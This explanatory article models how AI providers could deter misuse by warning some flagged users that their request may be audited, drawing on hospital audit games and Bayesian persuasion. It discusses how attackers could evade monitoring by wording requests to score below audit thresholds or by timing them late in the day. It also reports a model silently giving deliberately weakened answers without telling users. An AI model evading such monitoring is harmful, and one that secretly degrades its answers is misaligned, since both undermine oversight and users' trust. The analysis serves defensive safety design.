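# Deterring AI misuse by warning users that a flagged request may be reviewed

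## Flagged requests, scarce reviewers and the audit rate that deters

Companies that sell access to AI models have to watch for people who use the models to do harm. They rely mostly on software that screens requests as they arrive and flags those that resemble misuse. Staff later audit some of the flagged requests, reading them to establish what the user was doing. There are far more flags than staff have time to audit, and most of the flagged requests are innocent.

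One proposal for deterring more misuse with the same few audits is to warn some users, when their request is flagged, that someone may review it, and let them decide whether to continue. An honest user can proceed with little to fear. An attacker, meaning a user who intends misuse, has to weigh the value of the request against the chance of getting caught. In *To Warn or Not to Warn*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2019) modeled such warnings mathematically for hospitals, where employees sometimes open patient records they have no legitimate reason to read, and tested the model on hospital logs. Applying it to AI services is an inference that depends heavily on how similar the two settings are.

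Underneath the mathematics of warnings lies a simpler result, about how often an organisation has to audit before misuse stops paying.

### Four responses to a flag

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to list every service running on a company's public-facing servers. A security consultant under contract might routinely ask for this, and someone planning a break-in might ask in the same words. A classifier, a smaller AI system trained to recognise one kind of risky content, flags the request. The provider (the organisation that runs the chatbot) can now do one of four things.

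A provider can refuse a flagged request. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page from Claude's developer, Anthropic, requests that try to extract a model's hidden reasoning get no answer. The provider can also fall back, which means answering with a less capable model. On Anthropic's Fable models, a flagged request about biology goes to the weaker Opus 5 and one about hacking techniques goes to Opus 4.8. In both cases, the user gets a notice and the reply is labeled.

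The provider can warn the user, then wait for them to proceed or quit. In the hospital version, the dialog box might read "Your access may be investigated. Would you like to proceed?" Existing warnings on AI services are a little different. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes a notice that content may violate the company's policies, which is not quite the same as warning users that they may be audited.

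The system can also log a flagged request silently, giving the user the usual answer and adding the flag to a queue for possible audit. Anthropic, in an account of how it builds safeguards, describes classifiers that monitor for particular harms "while the main conversation flows naturally".

At least one real measure fits none of the four. Fortune (2026) reported that when Claude Fable 5 launched in June, it gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company's current help page instead describes visible switches to another model.

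A warning can deter a user only if they could still go ahead with the request. If the provider refuses it, the attacker gains nothing, so there is nothing left for the threat of an audit to deter. If the provider uses a fallback instead, the attacker gains less, perhaps a negligible amount. Applied to AI, the game that Yan and colleagues describe therefore concerns requests that are suspicious enough to flag but ordinary enough that the provider still serves them.

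In a post on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. The company prohibits some uses outright, such as writing ransomware. It also means to block "high-risk dual use", such as developing exploits or penetration testing, until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. A third category is benign work, such as debugging. The fourth, "low-risk dual use", falls between benign work and high-risk dual use. It includes scanning publicly accessible systems, so it covers the request about the servers. Anthropic expects to allow many low-risk dual-use requests while still blocking a large fraction as a safety margin. Warnings are best suited to the ones it allows.

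The provider's own decisions affect how many requests can be checked only after the model has answered. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a rewritten classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Requests that no longer trigger a fallback reach the strongest model, and if the provider still wants to check them, it has to do so afterwards.

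### Why most flags are false and most go unread

Because misuse is rare, most flags are false even when the classifier is good. In an invented example, a service handles a million requests a day, and 100 of them are misuse. The classifier flags 90% of the misuse and only 1% of the innocent requests. Staff can audit 500 flagged requests a day (the audit budget), which they draw at random.

| Invented example, one day | Misuse | Innocent | Total |
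|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Audited, on average | 4.5 | 495.5 | 500 |

Fewer than one flag in a hundred marks real misuse, because the classifier wrongly flags 1% of nearly a million innocent requests. Halving that error rate would still leave about 56 false flags for each true one. Each flagged attacker faces a 5% chance of an audit.

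Providers also flag broadly on purpose. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and says it knew this would frustrate legitimate users but judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Dangerous and legitimate biology requests are hard to tell apart, partly because the work overlaps. Making a live vaccine, for example, means growing the pathogen. Anthropic also notes that sophisticated attackers know how to disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research.

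The hospital figures follow the same pattern. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, staff opened records about 192,000 times on an average working day. The logging system raised roughly 461 alerts a day under rules such as "employee and patient share a last name". Yan and colleagues tested budgets of 30, 50 and 70 audits a day, enough to cover 6.5% to 15% of the alerts. They say the vast majority of alerts are false positives and real attacks are extremely rare.

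The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an unusually concrete, though peculiar, AI case that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. For eleven months, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers had not run on the work of some 50,000 contractors. The company later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the human side of about 133 million exchanges, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts. Anthropic's own teams had written 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest were deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found a handful of conversations with possible dual use but no clearly concerning misuse.

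This rate should not be applied elsewhere, because it comes from contractors rather than the general public and from a search for a single kind of harm. The set was also small enough for staff to read in full. Public services operate at a much larger scale, and Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, for reasons that include using the service from an unsupported region. Audits also take time. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a reviewer considers the surrounding conversation and the pattern of behaviour over time as well as the flagged material, because an automated system may detect a worrying signal without capturing the user's intent.

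### Committing to a lottery

A provider that can audit only 500 of 10,000 flagged requests must decide how to allocate those audits. The standard framing is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a policy first and the other observes it and picks the best reply. Here the provider commits to a probability of auditing each kind of flagged request, and the attacker learns those probabilities before deciding whether to attack.

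A provider that commits to an audit rate has to keep to it even when auditing looks pointless, so announcing the rate is not enough. If the audits work and misuse stops, every audit will turn up an innocent user, and a manager trying to save money will want to cut them. Attackers who foresee the cut have no reason to stay away. The provider avoids this problem if it has bound itself to the rate in advance.

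Computer scientists developed this kind of game for physical security. In a security game, a defender with too few guards to cover every target randomises where they go, because the attacker may watch the patrols first. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) lists deployments at Los Angeles International Airport and with the US Federal Air Marshals and the US Coast Guard, and proposes the same framework for AI oversight. Its proposals cover auditing training data, evaluating models and assigning models to tasks, but not warning users.

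*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) applies the security game to auditing. Its running example is a hospital that inspects its employees' access to health records. The defender can inspect only one of several targets, so it chooses a probability of inspecting each. Unlike in the standard security game, the defender also sets a fine, which an attacker pays only if an audit catches the attack. A harsh fine harms the defender too, even if nobody ever pays it, because it makes the workplace fearful. The economist Gary Becker had argued in 1968 that a society should balance the cost of crime against the costs of detection and punishment. *Audit Games* keeps that balance and adds an adversary who studies the policy and responds to it.

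They give several reasons for assuming that the attacker knows the policy. Attackers may learn it by surveillance, or the defender may publish it. Committing openly also gives the defender a better payoff than any Nash equilibrium, in which neither side commits and each does its best against the other. And security that depends on secrecy fails once the secret is out. A follow-up, *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014), allowed for several inspectors, some of whom lack the expertise or authority to audit certain targets. An AI provider would have a similar problem, since a reviewer who can judge a malware request may be unable to judge a question about toxins.

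The provider should also audit at random because attackers may know the policy. Suppose it always audits the 500 flags with the highest risk scores. An attacker who works this out can word a request to score slightly lower and face no chance of an audit. Auditing the first 500 flags of the day fails in the same way, because the attacker can wait until the afternoon. Kim and colleagues warn that even limited leakage lets attackers exploit a deterministic pattern. With a random draw, no score or time of day guarantees that a flagged request will escape an audit. Riskier kinds of request can have higher odds of an audit, but the selection must be random among requests that look alike to the attacker.

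Kim and colleagues grant that attackers will rarely see the whole policy, but defend assuming that they do as conservative, because a policy that holds up against a well-informed attacker should also hold up against a less-informed one. That seems right for evasion but is less clear for deterrence. An attacker who underestimates the odds of review will go ahead even when the true odds should have stopped him, so an attacker's ignorance can hurt the provider.

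### The rate at which misuse stops paying

Write a for the audit probability, the chance that staff audit a given flagged request. Let G be what the attacker gains if no audit follows, and L what the attacker loses if one does. The attacker then expects to lose L with probability a and to gain G with probability 1 − a. Misuse breaks even when

−aL + (1 − a)G = 0.

Moving the terms in a to one side gives G = a(G + L), so the break-even audit probability, or deterrence threshold, is

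a* = G / (G + L).

For an employee who opens the record of a patient with the same last name, Yan and colleagues set G at 400 and L at 2,000, guided by a domain expert. The threshold is 400/2,400, or one in six. Only the ratio matters, so any attacker who stands to lose five times what he stands to gain will stop when the audit rate reaches one in six. The payoffs for their other six alert types put the threshold between roughly 12% and 19%. The threshold could be quite different for an AI service, since a user who stands to lose only as much as he stands to gain has a threshold of one half.

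With the hospital payoffs and the invented service's 5% audit rate, the attacker expects −0.05 × 2,000 + 0.95 × 400 = +280. His expected payoff is +160 at a 10% audit rate and +16 at 16%, so he attacks in all three cases. A 5% audit rate therefore deters nobody in this model. The audits still have some value because they catch one flagged attack in twenty, but they don't reduce the number of attempts.

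Real attackers differ, which makes the threshold for deterrence less sharp. Someone with a career to lose might put L at twenty times G, and a 5% audit rate would be enough to stop him. Yan and colleagues assume a single attacker with fixed payoffs and perfect rationality, and list these assumptions among their study's limitations. They also assume that an attack always triggers an alert. If the classifier misses one attack in ten, as in the invented example, the provider has to audit about 18.5% of flags to give an attacker a one-in-six chance of an audit.

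Raising L is the other way to cross the threshold. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies fraud in settings such as welfare benefits and credit. It defines the cheat's payoff as the payment received minus the audit probability times the penalty, so cheating stops being profitable when that probability reaches the payment divided by the penalty. This is the same threshold if the penalty takes back the gain and adds the loss. The paper cites Chinese export-control fines of five to ten times the illicit turnover, which by this formula need an audit rate of only one in five to one in ten. It also cites Virginia's toll rules, which charge an evading driver the toll plus a fee of up to $100. With the full fee, auditing one driver in 21 would be enough to deter evasion of a $5 toll.

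### What happens exactly at the threshold

At an audit rate of exactly one in six, the attacker is indifferent between attacking and quitting, but the provider is much better off if he quits. In the hospital payoffs, an unaudited attack does the provider a harm, H, of 400, and an audited one brings it a benefit, R, of 100. At this rate the provider therefore loses about 317 on average if he attacks and nothing if he quits.

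Most work on these games uses the "strong" Stackelberg equilibrium, which assumes that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, which here means quitting. *Continuation-Adjusted Full-Support Indifference in a Feedback Stackelberg Attacker–Defender Attrition Game* (2025) still describes this as the standard convention, and Yan and colleagues adopt it too. The usual justification for this seemingly optimistic assumption is that a tiny adjustment by the defender can make the favourable choice strictly better for the attacker. This is true for a single pool of audits, where quitting becomes strictly better if the defender audits slightly more than one in six.

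Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, showed that the defence can fail when guards must follow fixed schedules. In their example, one patrol covers four targets along set routes. The strong equilibrium assigns the defender a payoff of −1/3, but no small change of plan makes the attacker prefer the intended target. Small changes get the defender close to −2/3 at best, while a quite different patrol plan gets close to −1/2. An AI provider whose reviewers can each judge only certain kinds of request may be closer to this case than to the single pool.

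The "weak" version assumes that ties go against the defender, so an optimal policy may not exist. If the attacker still attacks when the audit rate is exactly one in six, any higher rate deters him, but there is no lowest such rate for a cost-conscious provider to choose. Das and colleagues, who plan for the worst equilibrium, encounter this problem and settle for policies arbitrarily close to the optimum. In practice, a provider would leave a margin anyway because it can know G and L only roughly.

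The budget is a harder constraint than the ties. Auditing one in six of the invented service's 10,089 daily flags would take about 1,680 audits a day, and the service can manage 500. At the hospital, auditing alerts at the threshold for each type would take about 72 audits on an average day, slightly more than the largest budget Yan and colleagues tried. An organisation in this position can hire reviewers, cut false flags or raise the penalty. It can also use warnings to deter some of the misuse with the audits it already has.

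## How a warning stretches a small audit budget

If attackers stop only when the chance of an audit is at least one in six, a provider that can audit only 5% of its flagged requests deters nobody by spreading those audits evenly. It can instead pick 30% of flagged requests at random, warn those users that their request may be reviewed, and do all its auditing within that group. Each warned request then has a 5/30, or one-in-six, chance of being audited, so an attacker who sees the warning no longer gains by continuing. The other 70% of flagged requests go through with no warning and no audit.

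The provider audits the same number of requests, and 30% of attacks now stop. This is the core of Yan and colleagues' game, whose full version also handles several types of alert and a budget that runs down during the day.

### The four probabilities

A flagged request can get a warning or no warning, and in either case it can be audited or not. A signaling scheme sets the probability of each of these four combinations.

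| | Audit | No audit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | p₁ = 5% | q₁ = 25% | 30% |
| Silence | p₀ = 0% | q₀ = 70% | 70% |
| Total | a = 5% | 95% | 100% |

The four probabilities must add up to 1. The two in the audit column must add up to a, because the budget fixes how many requests staff can audit. The provider can choose any values within those limits.

An attacker who sees a warning knows that he is in the top row. His chance of an audit is therefore p₁/(p₁ + q₁), and if he proceeds he expects

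−L × p₁/(p₁ + q₁) + G × q₁/(p₁ + q₁).

He quits if this is zero or less, which happens when

p₁/(p₁ + q₁) ≥ G/(G + L) = a*.

This is the same deterrence threshold as before, but now the audit rate has to reach it only for warned requests. In the example, the chance of an audit after a warning is 0.05/0.30, or one in six, which leaves the attacker indifferent between continuing and quitting. The usual convention is to assume that he quits when indifferent. A provider can avoid relying on this assumption by warning 29% of requests instead, which raises the chance of an audit after a warning to about 17.2%.

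An attacker who sees no warning has nothing to decide, because the request goes through. An audit might catch him later but couldn't stop him, so the provider in this example doesn't audit requests that get no warning.

With the hospital payoffs (H = 400, R = 100) and no warnings, the provider's expected result from an attacker is

0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 400 = −375.

With warnings, it is

0.30 × 0 − 0.70 × 400 = −280.

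The hypothetical service has 90 flagged attackers and 500 audits a day. Under this scheme, about 27 of the attackers quit when they see the warning, and the other 63 get through without an audit. Without warnings, all 90 would go ahead and staff would catch four or five of them. The provider gives up those few catches to prevent about 27 attacks. It also shows the warning to about 3,000 innocent users a day, and these figures don't include any harm from scaring them off.

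### Why the attacker is no worse off

The attacker's expected payoff from trying is 280 with or without warnings. With them, he gains 400 in the 70% of cases where he sees no warning and zero in the other 30%.

The warning raises the provider's payoff from −375 to −280 because the attacker quits on the 30% of requests that get one. If he went ahead with all of them, he would lose 0.05 × 2,000 = 100 from the audits and gain 0.25 × 400 = 100 from the unaudited attacks, so he loses nothing by quitting. The provider would gain 5 from the audits and lose 100 from the unaudited attacks, so it avoids a net loss of 95 when he quits.

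Yan and colleagues prove that the attacker's payoff stays the same under the best scheme in their game. Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues had proved the same for guards protecting physical targets in *Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games* (2015). They also point out that no scheme of this kind can leave the attacker worse off, because he can always ignore the signal.

So warnings stop some attempts partway through, but they don't make a service less attractive to attackers. Someone who expected 280 before still expects 280, and in this model he tries just as often.

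The provider gains only because its interests and the attacker's aren't perfectly opposed. With the audits all going to warned requests, its gain from adding warnings works out as

a × (HL/G − R),

which in the example is 0.05 × (2,000 − 100) = 95. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is always the other's loss, so H equals G, R equals L, and the expression is zero. Attacks that are worth nothing to the attacker then cost the provider nothing either, and there is no point in preventing them. Xu and colleagues derive the general condition. When attacking pays, warnings help if HL is greater than GR. With the hospital payoffs, catching an attacker would have to be worth more than 2,000 to the provider, five times the harm of a missed attack, before warnings stopped being useful.

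### How far the budget stretches

The 30% in the example comes from a general rule. Let w be the share of flagged requests that get a warning. If all the audits fall on those requests, the chance of an audit after a warning is a/w. This has to be at least a*, so w can be no larger than a/a*. Warned attackers quit and the rest go ahead, which means that the largest share of attacks the provider can deter is

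a/a* = a × (G + L)/G,

up to a maximum of 1. Warnings therefore multiply the reach of the audit budget by (G + L)/G. With L at five times G, the multiplier is 6, so auditing 5% of flags deters 30% of attacks and auditing 10% would deter 60%.

| Attacker's loss if audited | Multiplier | Deterred at a = 5% | At a = 1% | At a = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the gain | 2 | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |
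| 5 times the gain | 6 | 30% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 20 times the gain | 21 | 100% | 21% | 2.1% |
| 999 times the gain | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Wherever the table shows 100%, the audit rate has reached the threshold, and an attacker who knows the rate would stay away without a warning. Warnings matter below the threshold, where they provide partial deterrence instead of none.

Warnings can't make up for a tiny audit budget, however. Suppose a provider has a million flagged requests a day and can audit a thousand of them, so a is 0.1%. To deter every attack, it needs 0.001 ≥ G/(G + L), so L must be at least 999 times G. An attacker who hopes to gain $1,000 would have to fear losing $999,000. If he stands to lose only five times his gain, the best possible warning scheme deters 0.6% of attacks.

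A provider in that position would gain more by raising a or L than by designing better warnings. It could raise a by having AI do some of the reviewing. Kim and colleagues suggest this for audits of training data, where weaker language models could take over some of the expensive human work, but they caution that these models may miss subtle manipulation. AI reviewers might also miss misuse that an attacker has disguised as ordinary research.

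### Why a warning on every flag fails

A warning deters only if it means the attacker's chance of an audit is higher than average. If every flagged request gets a warning, instead of 30% of them, the chance of an audit after a warning is just the average, 5%. An attacker who knows this expects a payoff of 280 from going ahead, so he ignores the warning.

In the table below, the audit budget stays at 5% and only the share of requests that get a warning changes. All audits go to warned requests, except in the first row, where no requests get a warning.

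| Share warned | Chance of an audit after a warning | Warned attacker | Provider's result | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | no warnings | – | −375 | 280 |
| 5% | 100% | quits | −380 | 380 |
| 15% | 33.3% | quits | −340 | 340 |
| 25% | 20% | quits | −300 | 300 |
| 30% | 16.7% | quits | −280 | 280 |
| 40% | 12.5% | proceeds | −375 | 280 |
| 100% | 5% | proceeds | −375 | 280 |

The provider's result improves steadily as it warns more people, until a warned user's chance of being audited drops below one in six. Then every warned attacker goes ahead, and the whole benefit of warning disappears. Since a provider can only guess at G and L, warning too few people is safer than warning too many. Warning 25% instead of 30% worsens its result by only 20 and would also stop attackers who stand to lose just four times what they gain.

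The second row shows the most open policy, in which the provider warns only the users whose requests it is certain to audit. It does slightly worse than giving no warnings, because the few attackers who would have been caught now quit and everyone else knows they are safe.

A warning on every flag could help in one way that the model leaves out. The attacker in the model already knows the audit rate, while a real one may believe that nobody reviews anything. A warning could correct that belief, though he would still go ahead if he then learned that the rate was only 5%.

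An attacker who receives a real warning also learns that the classifier flagged his request. In the model, he already expects this. *Bayesian Dissuasion with Bandit Exploration* (2024) describes a similar effect in tax enforcement. Tax authorities increasingly send letters and emails about the risks of not complying. If an authority uses data analysis to choose who gets them, receiving one suggests that it can detect violations, and the taxpayer may think an audit is more likely. An attacker might likewise respond to an AI service's warning by putting his chance of an audit above one in six.

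### Judges, air marshals and parking inspectors

The mathematics of splitting people into a warned group and a silent group comes from economics. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed that someone can often change a rational person's decision just by choosing what information that person gets, even when the person knows the choice is meant to influence them.

Their example is a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge initially believes that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. She would acquit everyone if she had no evidence, and convict 30% if an investigation always revealed the truth. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. It then points to guilt in 60% of cases and is correct in half of those,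 which is just enough for the judge to convict each time.

The 60% is 0.3 divided by 0.5, just as the 30% of deterred attacks is 0.05 divided by one-sixth. The judge must still believe that 30% of defendants are guilty overall, and the attacker must still face a 5% chance of an audit overall. The prosecutor or provider can choose only how to split that average between two messages. The best split uses one message that brings people exactly to the point where they change their decision, and another that leaves them certain. When the judge convicts, she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and when she acquits, she is sure the defendant is innocent. Similarly, a warned attacker is indifferent between attacking and holding back, and an attacker who gets no warning is sure of escaping an audit.

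Xu and colleagues applied the idea to security games. In their example, an airline passenger is considering an attack, and the defender has 9 air marshals for 20 flights, so each flight has a 45% chance of carrying one. The attacker gains 1 if there is no marshal and loses 1 if there is, so only a marshal probability of at least 50% would deter him. At 45%, he attacks. The defender loses 2 from an attack on an unprotected flight and gains 1 from an attack on a protected one, for an expected payoff of −0.65.

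Suppose the captain now announces a marshal on every flight that has one, and on enough of the others that 90% of flights have an announcement. Half of the announcements are true, so an attacker who hears one has no reason to continue. He attacks only on the 10% of flights without an announcement, and the defender's expected result improves to −0.2. If the number of flights grows and the defender always has one marshal fewer than half the number of flights, the loss approaches 0.5 without announcements and zero with them.

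*How Bayesian Persuasion Can Help Reduce Illegal Parking* (Hernández and Neeman, 2022) applies the same reasoning to law enforcement. A driver will park illegally unless the chance of a fine is at least one-third, and the city has only enough inspectors to make it one-quarter. If the city told drivers truthfully whether an inspector was nearby, it would deter them a quarter of the time. It can deter them three-quarters of the time by sending a message that the risk is "high" whenever an inspector is nearby and two-thirds of the time when none is. Drivers who see the message face a one-third chance of a fine, so they don't park illegally. The rule gives the same answer, since one-quarter divided by one-third is three-quarters.

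Hernández and Neeman expect this to work best where people can't see whether enforcement is happening, as with parking or tax evasion. It works less well for street crime, because it is hard to indicate that police are nearby without sending them. Users can't see audits of AI requests, so in this respect such audits are closer to tax audits than to police patrols.

The parking model also helps explain why the provider needs a private warning rather than a public announcement. Hernández and Neeman show that messages add nothing when the amount of enforcement is certain, because the city can do just as well by concentrating its inspectors on some streets. But drivers in their model are already on a particular street when they decide whether to park, whereas attackers can switch accounts. If an AI provider announced that it would audit flagged requests only from some accounts, attackers would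 use the others. With a private warning, an attacker learns which group he is in only after submitting the request.

*Signaling in Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Xu, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) notes that signals are useless in a standard two-player game where the leader can commit to any mix of actions. If a signal left the follower with beliefs that suited the leader, the leader could adopt the matching mix of actions all the time instead. The provider would likewise audit one in six of all flagged requests if it could. It needs warnings because its budget covers that rate for only some of them.

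All of these results depend on the sender keeping to its policy, even when successful deterrence makes the audits look pointless. Kamenica and Gentzkow ensure this by assuming that the law requires the prosecutor to report the full outcome of the investigation. Hernández and Neeman argue that the media would expose a city that sent false messages, and that the city would lose more from the end of deterrence than it gained by cheating. Xu, Freeman and colleagues also rely on reputation, in a game that the same leader plays many times. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) shows what can happen without commitment, in a model where a defender uses costly signals to discourage a challenger. The weaker type of defender would gain by switching to the signal that the plan reserves for the other type, so the plan fails and the defender can't reach the payoff that commitment allows.

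The public can see at least some of a city's parking enforcement, but an AI provider's audits happen inside the company, so outsiders would find it much harder to notice if the audits stopped.

### When attackers have different thresholds

The a/a* rule assumes that every attacker has the same threshold and that the provider knows it. If thresholds vary, warnings can reduce deterrence.

Suppose half of the attackers have a career to lose and put L at twenty times G, while the other half put it at five times G. The first half have a threshold of one in 21, or about 4.8%, so an ordinary 5% audit rate deters all of them. The other half still attack, so without warnings the provider deters 50% of attacks.

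If the provider now introduces the scheme from the example, it warns 30% of flagged requests and never audits the rest. Both kinds of attacker quit when they see the warning and go ahead when they don't. Deterrence falls from 50% to 30%, because the cautious attackers have learned that requests without a warning are never audited.

The provider can avoid this by continuing to audit one in 21 of the flagged requests that get no warning, which is just enough to keep the cautious attackers away. But this uses nearly all of its budget, leaving enough to warn only 2% of flagged requests and audit one in six of those. Total deterrence rises from 50% to 51%. Warnings now add very little, even though half of the attackers have the same payoffs as in the earlier case, where warnings worked well.

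Hernández and Neeman give a general condition for when splitting enforcement into a high level and a low level deters more people than spreading it evenly. Splitting helps when the first increases in enforcement deter few additional people and later increases deter many. If each additional bit of enforcement deters fewer people than the last, spreading it evenly is better.

They argue that the helpful shape is common, because enforcement seems to have little effect until it reaches a critical level. They cite a 1974 experiment in Kansas City in which doubling police patrols had almost no measurable effect on street crime, and a later one in Minneapolis in which doubling patrols at small "hot spots" cut total crime by 6% to 13%. They also cite laboratory experiments in which people chose between safer and riskier gambles, and the share choosing the safer one rose in an S-shape as the risk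 increased.

This evidence is suggestive, but it concerns street crime and gambling. The curve could have quite a different shape for people who misuse AI, particularly if they range from professionals with a lot to lose to anonymous users who would lose only an account. A provider could look for signs of that shape by varying the audit rate behind its warnings and counting how many suspicious requests users abandon.

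### Whether the warning is deceptive

In the example, staff audit only one in six requests that get a warning. The warning is still accurate, because "may be reviewed" means only that a review is possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, the most widely accepted definition of a lie is a statement that the speaker doesn't believe and wants someone else to believe. A provider that audits one in six warned requests believes its warning, so it isn't lying, but it would be if it stopped the audits and kept sending the warning.

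Some of the earlier security examples are harder to defend because they rely on false statements. Xu and colleagues imagine the captain announcing that a named air marshal is on board, which would be false on half the flights with the announcement. *Information as a Double-Edged Sword in Strategic Interactions* (Xu, 2018) describes a metro system with 10 ticket inspectors for 50 stations. The operator puts up a sign such as "inspection in progress" at every station with an inspector and at about three-quarters of the others. The scheme deters about 80% of fare evasion, but three out of four signs are false. Xu calls this deceptive signaling.

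Sobel (2019) argues in *Lying and Deception in Games* that a true statement can also deceive, and that not every lie does. Sobel defines a message as deceptive if the sender expects it to leave the receiver with beliefs further from the truth than some other available message would.

By this standard, whether a warning is deceptive depends on when the provider decides which requests to audit. Suppose it draws them before it sends the warnings. It then warns many attackers whose requests it knows nobody will read. Each of them believes that he has a one-in-six chance of an audit. Without a warning, he would have correctly believed that he had none. Those warnings are deceptive in Sobel's sense, even though they are accurate.

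Now suppose the provider warns 30% of flagged requests at random and draws one in six of the warned requests for audit at the end of the day. When the warning appears, nobody knows which requests staff will audit. A warned attacker's chance of being audited really is one in six, and his estimate would have been less accurate without the warning. The probabilities and the deterrence are the same as before, but the provider no longer deceives anyone.

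Yan and colleagues' auditor works in this second way. In the earlier security games, the defender placed the guards before sending the signal, so the defender knew something the attacker didn't. In the audit game, the warning comes first, when the auditor knows no more than the attacker. Yan and colleagues present this reversed order as a technical difficulty, but it also makes the warning more honest.

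One could object that even the first version deceives nobody, since the attacker knows the policy and correctly works out his odds. The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* raises the same puzzle about a predator that imitates its prey's mating signal. Once the prey have learned that the signal is equally likely to come from a mate or a predator, it no longer pushes their beliefs in the wrong direction, so it may no longer count as deceptive.

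Whether or not this defence holds for attackers, it does little for innocent users, who have no reason to study the policy. Someone who sees "your request may be reviewed" might reasonably assume that a person will probably read it. The provider could fix this by publishing the odds, for instance with a notice that staff review about one in six of the requests that get this warning. In the model, this would not weaken deterrence, because the attacker is already assumed to know the odds.

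Telling users what it means to receive no warning would be more awkward. Hernández and Neeman's city has the same difficulty. Its second message is that enforcement is "as usual", when there is no chance of a fine, and they suggest thinking of it as a moratorium on enforcement. An AI provider that followed the scheme in the example would not audit 70% of its flagged requests. If it also told all its users that any flagged request may be reviewed, that would be untrue for most of them.

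## The signaling audit game and its test on hospital records

The 30% scheme assumes that the provider knows how many requests will be flagged that day. In practice, the provider has to decide whether to warn each user before it knows the day's total. The signaling audit game, which Yan and colleagues tested on records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, deals with this by recalculating the best policy every time an alert arrives.

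### Warning now, auditing at midnight

The game covers one day. An employee requests a patient's record, and the logging system raises an alert if the request matches one of its rules. The auditor sets the four probabilities of the signaling scheme for that alert and uses them to decide at random whether to warn the employee. When the day ends, the auditor randomly selects which alerts staff will audit, using the probabilities set when each alert came in.

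The hospital already had a cruder version of this. In 2018, it announced that anyone opening the record of a celebrity or other public figure would see a pop-up asking for a justification. The employee could still open the record, knowing that the system would log the access for a possible audit. Yan and colleagues point out that this policy does not optimise when to warn or what to audit.

Timing was simpler in earlier security games. In the air marshal example from Xu and colleagues, the marshals are already on board when the captain speaks, so an announcement can't use up any more of them. The defender can also work out the signals for every flight before the day begins. In the audit game, each warning given in the morning is a commitment that staff must honour at midnight, so it leaves less auditing capacity for the afternoon.

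The game keeps track of this by charging the budget as soon as the signal goes out. If V is the cost of one audit, a warning reduces the remaining budget by

V × p₁/(p₁ + q₁),

and silence reduces it by

V × p₀/(p₀ + q₀).

The expected spending after each signal is the chance of an audit multiplied by its cost, V. In the 30% scheme, with V equal to 1, each warning uses an average of one-sixth of an audit and staying silent uses none, so a budget of 50 audits can support 300 warnings. Warnings are assigned at random, so the auditor may spend more or less than expected in the morning, and the next calculation starts from the remaining budget.

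### Seven calculations for every alert

An exact solution would have to plan for every possible sequence of alerts, which Yan and colleagues consider impractical. They instead treat each alert as independent of earlier ones and use a forecast in place of later ones. They model the attacker's choice of which type of alert to trigger, such as "same last name" or "neighbour", but not his choice of when to attack.

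The problem is still circular, because the best policy depends on which type the attacker will choose, and his choice depends on the policy. For each of the seven types, such as "same last name", the algorithm finds the best policy under which that type is the attacker's best choice. The auditor then adopts the policy with the best result.

Each of these seven calculations is a linear program, a standard method for finding the best values of several quantities when the goal and the limits are all linear. Here the quantities are the four probabilities for each type and the part of the remaining budget set aside for it. For the type that the attacker supposedly chooses, the program maximises

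p₀R − q₀H − usability cost,

which is the auditor's expected result, given that a warned attacker quits and leaves both sides with zero. The usability cost multiplies the share of users warned by the chance that an innocent user gives up, the number of alerts still expected and the cost of each abandoned request.

The solution has to meet these conditions:

- The attacker's expected payoff, q₀G − p₀L, is at least as high for the supposed type as for any other.
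- For every type, q₁G − p₁L is zero or less, so a warned attacker has no reason to proceed.
- For every type, the audit probability p₀ + p₁ equals the expected value of b/(V × d), where b is the budget set aside for that type and d is the number of such alerts still to come.
- The four probabilities for each type add up to 1, and the amounts set aside add up to no more than the remaining budget.

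The auditor can't know d, so Yan and colleagues model it as a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of independent arrivals, and estimate its average from earlier days' logs. This fits the hospital's figures fairly well for most alert types. The main exception is neighbour alerts, which averaged 140 a day with a standard deviation of 23, about twice what a Poisson distribution would give. On an unusually busy day, the morning's audit rates would turn out to have been too high.

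The forecast also gives attackers an opening late in the day. Most alerts arrive between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., so an auditor who trusted the logs would expect hardly any more by late evening and would plan to have spent the whole budget by then. An attacker who waited until 11 p.m. would then face no chance of an audit.

Yan and colleagues' remedy is "knowledge rollback". Once the expected number of remaining alerts falls below a set level, the auditor stops updating that estimate and uses the one from the previous alert. Planning for more alerts than are likely to come lowers the audit rate for each one and saves some budget for the end of the day. In the test, the auditor's expected loss approached zero at the end of at least seven of the fifteen days, so waiting gave the attacker no obvious advantage.

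All this took an average of 0.06 seconds per alert on a laptop, so an employee would be unlikely to notice the delay.

### Why only one type of alert gets warnings

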